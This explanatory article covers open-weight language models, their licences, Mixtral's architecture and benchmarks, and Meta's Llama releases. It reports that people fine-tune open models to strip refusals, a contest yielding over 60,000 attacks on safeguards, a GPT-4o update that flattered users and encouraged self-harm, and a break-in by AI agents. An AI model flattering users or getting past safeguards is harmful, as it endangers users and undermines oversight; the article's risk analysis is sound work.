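# Open-weight large language models, from Mixtral 8x7B to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the debate over their misuse

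## What it means to release a language model's weights

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose weights, the parameters set during training, anyone can download. The company that trained it puts the weights on a public site as a set of very large files, usually on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Other people can then run the model on their own machines, study it and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). Anthropic's Claude is closed, while Meta's Llama models, Mixtral from the French company Mistral AI, and DeepSeek and Kimi from China are open. As open models have grown more capable, companies, researchers and governments have come to disagree over whether publishing them makes serious misuse easier, and whether the benefits justify that. Much of the disagreement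 is about what a developer gives away with the files.

### Models, tokens and weights

A language model continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A chatbot produces all its text by repeating this process. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it trained GPT-2, an early and much-discussed example, "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

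A language model consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights are random before training. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real passage, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The first and longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The report estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others.

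Releasing a model's weights means publishing a long list of numbers, called parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. Those files, with a modest amount of code specifying how the layers are arranged, are enough to run the model. Nearly all the expense is in finding the numbers, and copying them costs almost nothing.

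### What a downloader can do

A customer of a closed service sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can see the request, block it, change the model behind the service or retire it. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer, who then has none of these controls. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared closed models to helpers whose every meeting a company controls, and open-weight models to helpers "you just get to take home".

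People who download a model's weights can run it privately on their own computers. A hospital can use it without patient records leaving the building, and a user without a reliable internet connection can run a small model offline. They can also fine-tune the model, changing its weights by continuing its training on a new and much smaller set of data. People do this to improve a model in a language its developer neglected, or to adapt it to a profession. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but on their own servers and terms.

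With the weights, researchers can also inspect a model's internal numbers, which an API does not supply. Some research into how a model arrives at its answers depends on them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count such inspection among the main benefits of openness, along with outside checks on developers' claims and less concentration of power in a few firms. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has a stake in openness because it publishes open models itself. Finally, a downloaded copy is permanent, so a business that builds on it need not worry that the supplier will raise the price or switch the model off.

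Size limits who can use released weights. Few people own a machine that can hold Kimi K3, and the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* says the model is accessible mainly to organisations with substantial computing infrastructure, although some developers ran it on clusters of consumer graphics cards. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the very largest open models is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. That is reasonable for now, but size is not a firm limit, because developers can transfer capabilities to smaller models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which about 1,000 examples from leading models were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so it also works with closed models.

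### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The phrase comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code from which a program is built. A language model has more parts than that, and a developer can publish them separately:

- the weights
- the code that processed the data and trained the model
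- the training data, or a description of it
- a licence, which sets out what others may do with the rest

Most well-known open releases consist of the weights, some code for running them and a licence. Their developers keep the training data private.

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, developers must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, the organisation explains that developers must share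 the data they legally can, say where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records. Some people wanted all training data to be published, but the organisation replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of them research projects, passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mistral had released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive licences, but the model failed because its data and training code were missing. Kimi K3 would fail on its licence alone, since some businesses need Moonshot's permission to use it. CBS News nonetheless describes Kimi as open source as well as open-weight.

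These differences matter a great deal for transparency but less for misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model, with or without its training data.

### What four licences allow

Two of the common licences, the *Apache License 2.0* (2004) and the *MIT License*, are ordinary software licences that AI developers adopted. SPDX's public catalogue contains the full text of both. Meta wrote its own terms, and its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) share the same main provisions. Moonshot AI based the Kimi K3 licence on the wording of the MIT License and added commercial conditions.

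| Licence | Who may use the model commercially | Duties | Limits on purpose | Ending the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Pass on the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | None | Irrevocable, but a user who brings a patent suit over the work loses the patent rights |
| MIT | Anyone | Keep the copyright and permission notice | None | No termination clause |
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | Anyone, except that companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission, and Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models to people or companies based in the European Union | Display "Built with Llama"; begin the name of any published model built with Llama or its outputs with "Llama" | Meta's acceptable use policy | Meta may end it for a breach, and the user must then delete the model |
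| Kimi K3 | Anyone, except that firms selling access to models need a separate agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Display "Kimi K3" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Applicable law | No termination clause |

Meta counts users in the month before a model's release, so the threshold applies to companies that are already very large but not to a start-up that grows past it later. When the clause first appeared, with Llama 2, Fortune (2023) interpreted it as a way to lock out rivals. Moonshot's threshold is far lower, and the newsletter Interconnected observed that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A company of any size that uses Kimi K3 only internally owes Moonshot nothing, so the clause mainly protects Moonshot's own business of selling access to the model.

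Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, individuals who live in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there also do not receive the licence's rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

Of the four, only Meta's licence forbids a list of harmful uses, and its effectiveness is doubtful. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue a company it can identify, but it is close to useless against an anonymous person with a copy on a private machine, as is an instruction to delete the file.

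### Which protections a developer loses, and which stay

Developers of closed models rely on several layers of protection, because each of them leaks. Some of these layers are in the weights. The rest are deployment safeguards, which surround the model and work only while the developer controls access to it. On release the developer loses the following, at least for every copy outside its own service:

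- Monitoring. A developer can search the traffic on its own service for signs of abuse. It sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines.
- Filters. These are separate programs that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, but users can trivially switch them off.
- Bans. Without accounts, there is nobody to check at the door and nobody to shut out.
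- Patches. The developer can publish a corrected version, which helps only if users choose to install it.
- Withdrawal. The old copies go on working.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

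During post-training, developers train a model to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy still declines them until someone fine-tunes it to stop. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models to remove their refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident, too. Researchers are working on tamper resistance, which means making safeguards in the weights harder to undo, but Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any such safeguard. The realistic aim is to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data required.

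Removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training is a sturdier protection than training a model to refuse, because an attacker who strips out the refusals must still supply the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole scientific domains can work well, but that filtering out narrow topics has not. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer networks.

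Closed models are also vulnerable to misuse. One public contest cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. But the developer of a closed model can respond to an attack once it comes to light.

The usual measure of a release's harm is marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including search engines and older models. The loss of safeguards alone therefore doesn't show how much harm a release does. Marginal risk is hard to measure. Developers mostly report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a high score on a biology or hacking benchmark is only indirect evidence of what a person could do with the model's help.

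### From GPT-2 to late 2026

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to impersonate others and to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It published only a version with 124 million parameters. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It expected other groups to reproduce the model eventually, but wanted to allow time for discussion first.

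Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative, with some seeing nothing special in the model and suspecting a bid for publicity. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish the models from smallest to largest and look for misuse between releases. It released a 355-million-parameter version that month, partly because it believed many others could already train something similar. This was a marginal-risk argument, though OpenAI didn't call it that. When it released the 774-million-parameter version in August, OpenAI disclosed that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.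 It released the full model in November.

Outside partners had tested the full GPT-2 model by the time OpenAI released it. Participants in a Cornell University survey rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which was not enough to rely on alone. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

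That outcome is weak evidence about later models, because GPT-2 was so limited that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The staged release procedure is more relevant to them, but a developer cannot take back a stage it has already published, though it can stop before the next one. The main events since then are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta offers the first Llama model for research only, as SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* records |
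| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 and allows commercial use |
| December 2023 | Mistral AI publishes Mixtral 8x7B |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 under the MIT licence |
| July 2025 | The European Union completes its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3; more than 70 companies urge policymakers not to prohibit open weights |
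| Summer 2026 | Hugging Face uses GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI and Z.AI publish their framework for managing the risks of frontier open-weight models |

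## How Mixtral 8x7B works and how well it performed

On 8 December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released the weights of a new model, Mixtral 8x7B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It posted a link to the 87-gigabyte download on social media, with no explanation. Willison (2023), in *Mixtral of experts*, called this a neat marketing trick that the company had used before. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central copy that could be taken down. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), followed three days later.

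Mistral released a base model, which only continues text, and Mixtral Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the closed model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. It needed about a fifth as much computing per token as Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open model at the time, because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. Many of the largest open models since have used the same design.

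### One layer, step by step

Mixtral has 32 layers, and every token passes through them in order. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, which each layer revises. The first part of a layer, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a passage about rivers and one about loans. The second part, the feed-forward block, processes each token's vector separately.

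In a dense model, the ordinary kind, each layer has one feed-forward block and every token goes through it. Each Mixtral layer has eight such blocks, the experts, and uses two of them for any one token. A very small network, the router, determines which two:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a grid of 4,096 × 8 parameters. This gives eight scores, one per expert.
2. The software keeps the two highest scores and replaces the other six with minus infinity.
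3. A function known as softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, six experts get a share of exactly zero.
4. The two remaining experts process the vector. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's share and adds the two together.

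With the experts numbered from 1 to 8, the formula in Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, is:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x \cdot W_g))_i \cdot E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *W<sub>g</sub>* is the router's grid of parameters, *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *y* is the combined result. Machine-learning papers often call the shares "weights" too, but the model computes the shares anew for each token, while the downloaded weights stay fixed.

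Suppose the router's scores for one token are 0.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.9, 1.4, −1.2, 0.0 and 0.6. Experts 2 and 5 have the highest scores, 2.1 and 1.4. Since *e*<sup>2.1</sup> is about 8.17 and *e*<sup>1.4</sup> about 4.06, expert 2 gets a share of 8.17 ÷ (8.17 + 4.06) = 0.67, and expert 5 gets 0.33. Each expert actually returns 4,096 numbers, but suppose for simplicity that expert 2 returns only two, (1, −2), and expert 5 returns (4, 1). The result is 0.67 × (1, −2) + 0.33 × (4, 1), or about (2, −1). The software saves computation by not running the other six experts. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and eight experts.

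Mistral trained Mixtral's routers and experts together on data from the open web, without deciding what each expert would do. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a well-known difficulty with this kind of training. An expert learns nothing from tokens sent to other experts, so a router can overload a few experts while the rest stay undertrained. One remedy is to penalise uneven use during training. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) did this with a small research model whose data and code are public. Mistral published neither for Mixtral, so outsiders cannot check how it dealt with the problem.

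### Parameters, memory and computing cost

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them for each token. Both numbers can be calculated from the model dimensions that Jiang and colleagues published. The total is lower than the 56 billion (8 × 7 billion) that the name suggests.

Attention uses four grids of parameters. Two are 4,096 × 4,096, and the other two are 4,096 × 1,024 because Mixtral has 32 attention heads (parallel units, each working with 128 numbers) for one side of the calculation but only 8 for the other. Each expert has three grids of 4,096 × 14,336. Two expand the vector to 14,336 numbers, and the third shrinks it back. The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with one grid to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn the last vector into token scores. The table below lists these two grids as embeddings and leaves out a few hundred thousand parameters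 that rescale the vectors.

| Part | Calculation | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 42 million | 42 million |
| Experts, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176 million each | 1,409 million (eight) | 352 million (two) |
| Router, one layer | 4,096 × 8 | 0.03 million | 0.03 million |
| All 32 layers | 32 × the sum of the above | 46.4 billion | 12.6 billion |
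| Embeddings | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| **Whole model** | | **46.7 billion** | **12.9 billion** |

The "7B" in the name refers to Mistral 7B, an earlier dense model with the same architecture but one feed-forward block per layer. The same calculation gives that model 7.2 billion parameters, so eight complete copies would have 58 billion. Mixtral has about 11 billion fewer because it multiplies only the feed-forward blocks by eight and stores the attention and embedding parameters once.

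The memory Mixtral needs depends on its total parameter count, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, the usual precision, the model takes up 93 billion bytes, which matches the 87-gigabyte download if a gigabyte means 2<sup>30</sup> bytes. A data-centre graphics card of the time typically held 80 gigabytes at most, so the uncompressed model needed two. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter reduces quality somewhat but shrinks Mixtral to about 23 billion bytes, roughly the capacity of the best consumer graphics card of 2023.

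For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Mixtral therefore needs roughly 26 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the dense Llama 2 70B. In its announcement, Mistral said Mixtral was six times as fast as Llama 2 70B and matched the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model.

Jiang and colleagues were more careful, noting that the active parameter count ignores memory and how fully the hardware is used, that routing adds work, and that the design is best suited to processing many tokens together. This is because a computer spends much of its time reading weights from memory. When serving one user, Mixtral reads only two experts per layer for each token. If it processes eight tokens at once and they are spread at random, it reads about seven of the eight experts, and uses each for only about two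 tokens. A dense model also reads all its weights, but uses each one for all eight tokens. Mixtral overcomes this disadvantage once there are enough tokens to keep every expert busy, which is easier for a company with many customers to arrange than for a person running the model at home.

### Results against Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5

Jiang and colleagues reported these scores. All are percentages except MT Bench, in which another language model grades conversations out of 10.

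| Benchmark | Task | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 69.9 | 70.0 | **70.6** |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 85.1 | 85.2 | **85.8** |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 49.8 | 52.2 | **60.7** |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 53.6 | 57.1 | **58.4** |
| HellaSwag | Picking the likeliest continuation of a passage | **87.1** | 85.5 | 86.7 |
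| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | **83.2** | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| MT Bench | Conversation (chat versions) | 6.86 | **8.32** | 8.30 |

Mixtral's lead in programming is large, but its lead on MMLU is too small to mean much, and it came last on WinoGrande. In a longer comparison with Llama 2 70B alone, Mixtral scored higher on nine of twelve benchmarks, including a competition-maths test on which it scored 28.4% against 13.8%. It scored lower on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Jiang and colleagues wrote in their summary that Mixtral matched or beat both other models on every benchmark, but elsewhere in the paper they wrote "most", which is more accurate.

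Mistral reran the Llama models with its own testing software, which makes the comparison with Mixtral fairer than one that uses Meta's published figures. Test conditions can affect scores more than the choice of model does. On GSM8K, Mixtral scored 58.4% when given five worked examples, and 74.4% when given eight and scored on the most common of several answers. Llama 2 70B gained just as much from the change.

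Mixtral also beat Llama 2 70B on translated versions of three benchmarks in each of four languages: French, German, Spanish and Italian. On MMLU in French, for example, it scored 70.9% against 64.3%. Jiang and colleagues attributed these results to a larger proportion of multilingual text in the training data. In another test, they hid a passkey at random positions in long texts, and Mixtral found it every time, up to its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

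Comparing Mixtral with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design, because the two models also differed in their training data. Li warns against treating comparisons between separately trained models as evidence about architecture. The OLMoE experiments are better evidence. In them, Muennighoff and colleagues compared the two designs under controlled conditions and found that mixture-of-experts models trained about twice as fast as dense models with the same number of active parameters.

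People's preferences gave a similar picture to the benchmarks. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. On 22 December 2023 Mixtral Instruct had a rating of 1121 and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model, had 1243. Mixtral's expected score against it was:

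$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1243 - 1121)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{0.305}} \approx 0.33$$

Visitors would thus have preferred Mixtral's answer about one time in three, counting a tie as half a win. Against the best version of GPT-3.5, rated 1117, its expected score was almost exactly half. Jiang and colleagues also called Mixtral the best open-weight model "by a large margin". It had the highest rating of the open models, but the next two were rated 1110, and an 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of the time. Its lead over the chat version of Llama 2 70B, rated 1077, was larger and corresponds to 56%.

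The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. According to Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B*, the model ranked 5th of 33 tracked models at its release but had fallen to 204th of 248 by 2026. Its score is 113, and the best model's is 173.

### What the experts specialise in

Despite their name, Mixtral's experts did not obviously specialise by subject, which surprised Jiang and colleagues. They ran the model on parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and counted how often each expert was among the two in use at the first, middle and last layers. The counts were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only the counts for a set of computer-generated maths problems stood out, and the difference was slight.

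"Mixtral of Experts" did report that the choice of expert followed patterns in the form of the text. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did "Question" in English, and the spaces that indent code always did. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. If experts were chosen at random, two consecutive tokens would have the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. The rate was about 14% in the first layer, but between 24% and 28% in the middle layer. This repetition makes it useful to keep recently used experts in fast memory, but a run of similar tokens can overload the machine that holds a popular expert.

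If all of Mixtral's knowledge of biology were in a few experts, a developer could delete those experts to limit misuse before publishing the weights. The routing results show no sign of such a separation. But Muennighoff and colleagues found that the smaller, more numerous experts in another model, OLMoE, do specialise by subject and by vocabulary. Even so, an expert used heavily for one subject may not contain everything the model knows about it, so deleting that expert might leave much of the knowledge in place.

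### What was new, and how the design changed

The routing method predates Mixtral. Li traces the idea of a network that divides its inputs among experts to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues. In that early design, all the experts usually ran for every input, so adding experts added computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts with the highest scores, which let a model grow without a matching rise in computation per token. Google's GShard then used two experts per token in a translation model with more than 600 billion parameters, and Google's Switch Transformer used one.

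Mixtral's contribution was to put the mixture-of-experts design into a good general-purpose model that anyone could download and use commercially. Mistral also contributed code to vLLM, a free program for running language models, so people could serve Mixtral efficiently without writing their own software. Li similarly credits Mixtral with showing that outside developers could deploy and reproduce a conventional mixture of experts, though it added nothing to the theory of routing.

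Later developers split the feed-forward blocks into many more, smaller experts, an approach associated above all with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mixtral's routers have only 28 possible pairs of experts to choose from in each layer, while a router that selects 4 of 128 experts has more than 10 million possible combinations, so it can match the computation to the token much more finely. The figures below come from Jiang and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues, Li, vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* and News.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

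| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| OLMoE (2024) | 64 | 8 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 128 | 8 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 384 | 8, plus 1 shared | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3% |
| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | 128 | 4, plus 1 shared | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 5% |
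| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 128 | 4, plus 1 shared | about 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5% |

A shared expert processes every token, regardless of the router's scores. Developers include one to keep common knowledge in one place, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. They disagree about whether it helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found it ineffective and Alibaba left it out of Qwen3, but Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 and Mistral now uses it too.

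Large models now use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation per token but doesn't make the models easier to store. Mistral Large 4 uses about four times as many parameters per token as Mixtral but has more than twenty times as many in total. Even at half a byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 500 gigabytes, and every example in its documentation uses eight data-centre graphics cards.

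### Mistral's models and release policy since 2023

Mistral did not publish all of its models. When it released Mixtral, it offered a stronger model, Mistral-medium, only through its paid service, as Willison noted. That service listed Mixtral as "mistral-small". In February 2024 the company launched a closed flagship, Mistral Large. A summary on the teaching site DAIR.AI, *Mistral Large*, reports that it ranked second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. That April Mistral released a larger open Mixtral, 8x22B. In July it published the weights of its next flagship, *Mistral Large 2.0* (Mistral AI, 2024), but under its own research licence instead of Apache 2.0.

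Mistral's licence terms have varied since then. Mistral Large 3, a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters, came out under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. That month the company also released a programming model, Devstral 2, under Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025). Despite its name, this licence gives no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, which makes it stricter than the Kimi K3 licence, which still allows them internal use. In 2026 Mistral returned to Apache 2.0 for a smaller model, Mistral Small 4, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), but Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists another modified MIT licence for Medium 3.5.

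Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", is Mistral's current flagship. The company offered it through its own service on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. News.at reports that the licence allows commercial use and further training, but anyone selling access to the model needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Moonshot set a similar condition for Kimi K3. Mixtral had no such condition, so any cloud company could sell it without paying Mistral.

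Mistral Large 4 puts Mistral close to the leading open developers, but not ahead of them overall. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, reports that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, up from 28% for the October preview and level with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Mistral says it has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Chinese open models score higher. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that the preview trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 on one programming benchmark but beat both on a legal one.

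Mistral achieved this with modest resources. It trained Large 4 on about 3,800 graphics processors. The training took two months, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had raised roughly $6 billion in total over three years, compared with hundreds of billions for other laboratories. About half of that came in September 2026, when investors put in €3 billion and valued the company at more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. In August, the company also began selling access to Z.AI's GLM models alongside its own.

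Mistral's approach to safety has changed more than its licensing. In 2023 it left moderation almost entirely to whoever ran the model. The company said in its announcement that Mixtral could be prompted to refuse some requests, and that without such a prompt it "will just follow whatever instructions are given". Anyone with the weights could leave the prompt out, and criminals later built tools on the model.

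Mistral released Large 4 in stages. It monitored the October preview and automatically blocked malicious requests. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Mistral meanwhile gave security experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions, so they could test its capabilities before the public had the weights. The company acknowledges that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier. It says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with them, the highest rate it has measured among open models. That figure applies only to the model as Mistral published it, before anyone else fine-tunes it.

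Mistral's leaders see losing control of published weights as part of the benefit. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers cannot use closed models to defend their networks because the developers restrict access to them. Pierre Stock, the vice president of science, added that cutting off access becomes much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. Mixtral is a small example of this. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* records that the company withdrew the model from its own service on 30 March 2025. Mistral still links to the weights, and existing copies work as before.

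## Meta's turn to open weights with Llama, and away from them

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025 and became the best-known corporate defender of openness. In April 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark. It has since published two more sets of weights but kept its most capable model closed. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so at first it had less to lose by giving models away than companies that sell access to them did. Its decisions about openness followed its business interests at least as closely as its view of the risks.

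### The LLaMA leak

*Runaway LLaMA* records that in February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The models were good for their size. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks.

On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the models. CyberScoop reported that the weights were soon easy to find in several torrents, and that someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own code page. When VICE asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it. The company said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also appeared to be filing takedown requests, according to Boughedda's summary of VICE's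 reporting.

A takedown request can make a website remove a link, but the weights were already spreading by torrent, with no central copy to remove. Vetting the recipients was also a weak protection, because a single leak was enough. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the weights on, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

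On 6 June two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter (US Senate, 2023) accepted that open models help research and competition. But they argued that Meta should have expected the leak, had apparently made no meaningful assessment of the risk, and could not take the model back from criminals. As an example of its missing safeguards, they said LLaMA wrote a note from a supposed son asking for money to get out of trouble, which ChatGPT refused to write. Their evidence of actual misuse was thin, consisting of automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers.

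The senators asked for answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told Meta's staff that week that the company remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public and allowed commercial use.

Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA's release had made little difference, because a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had published a better model, Falcon. This marginal-risk argument was reasonable by June, but it could not have justified Meta's decision in February, because Falcon came out after the leak. Also, if every developer can point to another's model, no release counts as adding risk, even when the releases together add a lot.

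### Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 2 came in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Besides the limit on very large companies, its licence barred users from training other language models on its outputs. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful answers.

On 23 July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model until 2026. The model is dense. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the amount of training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as running a model, because the computer must also work backwards through the layers to find how to adjust each weight. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the training compute *C* was therefore:

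$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is nearly four times the level at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Meta reported using about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the final training run would have cost about $62 million, before salaries and experiments.

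Meta's paper compared the model with the leading closed models of the time. All the scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | **89.9** |
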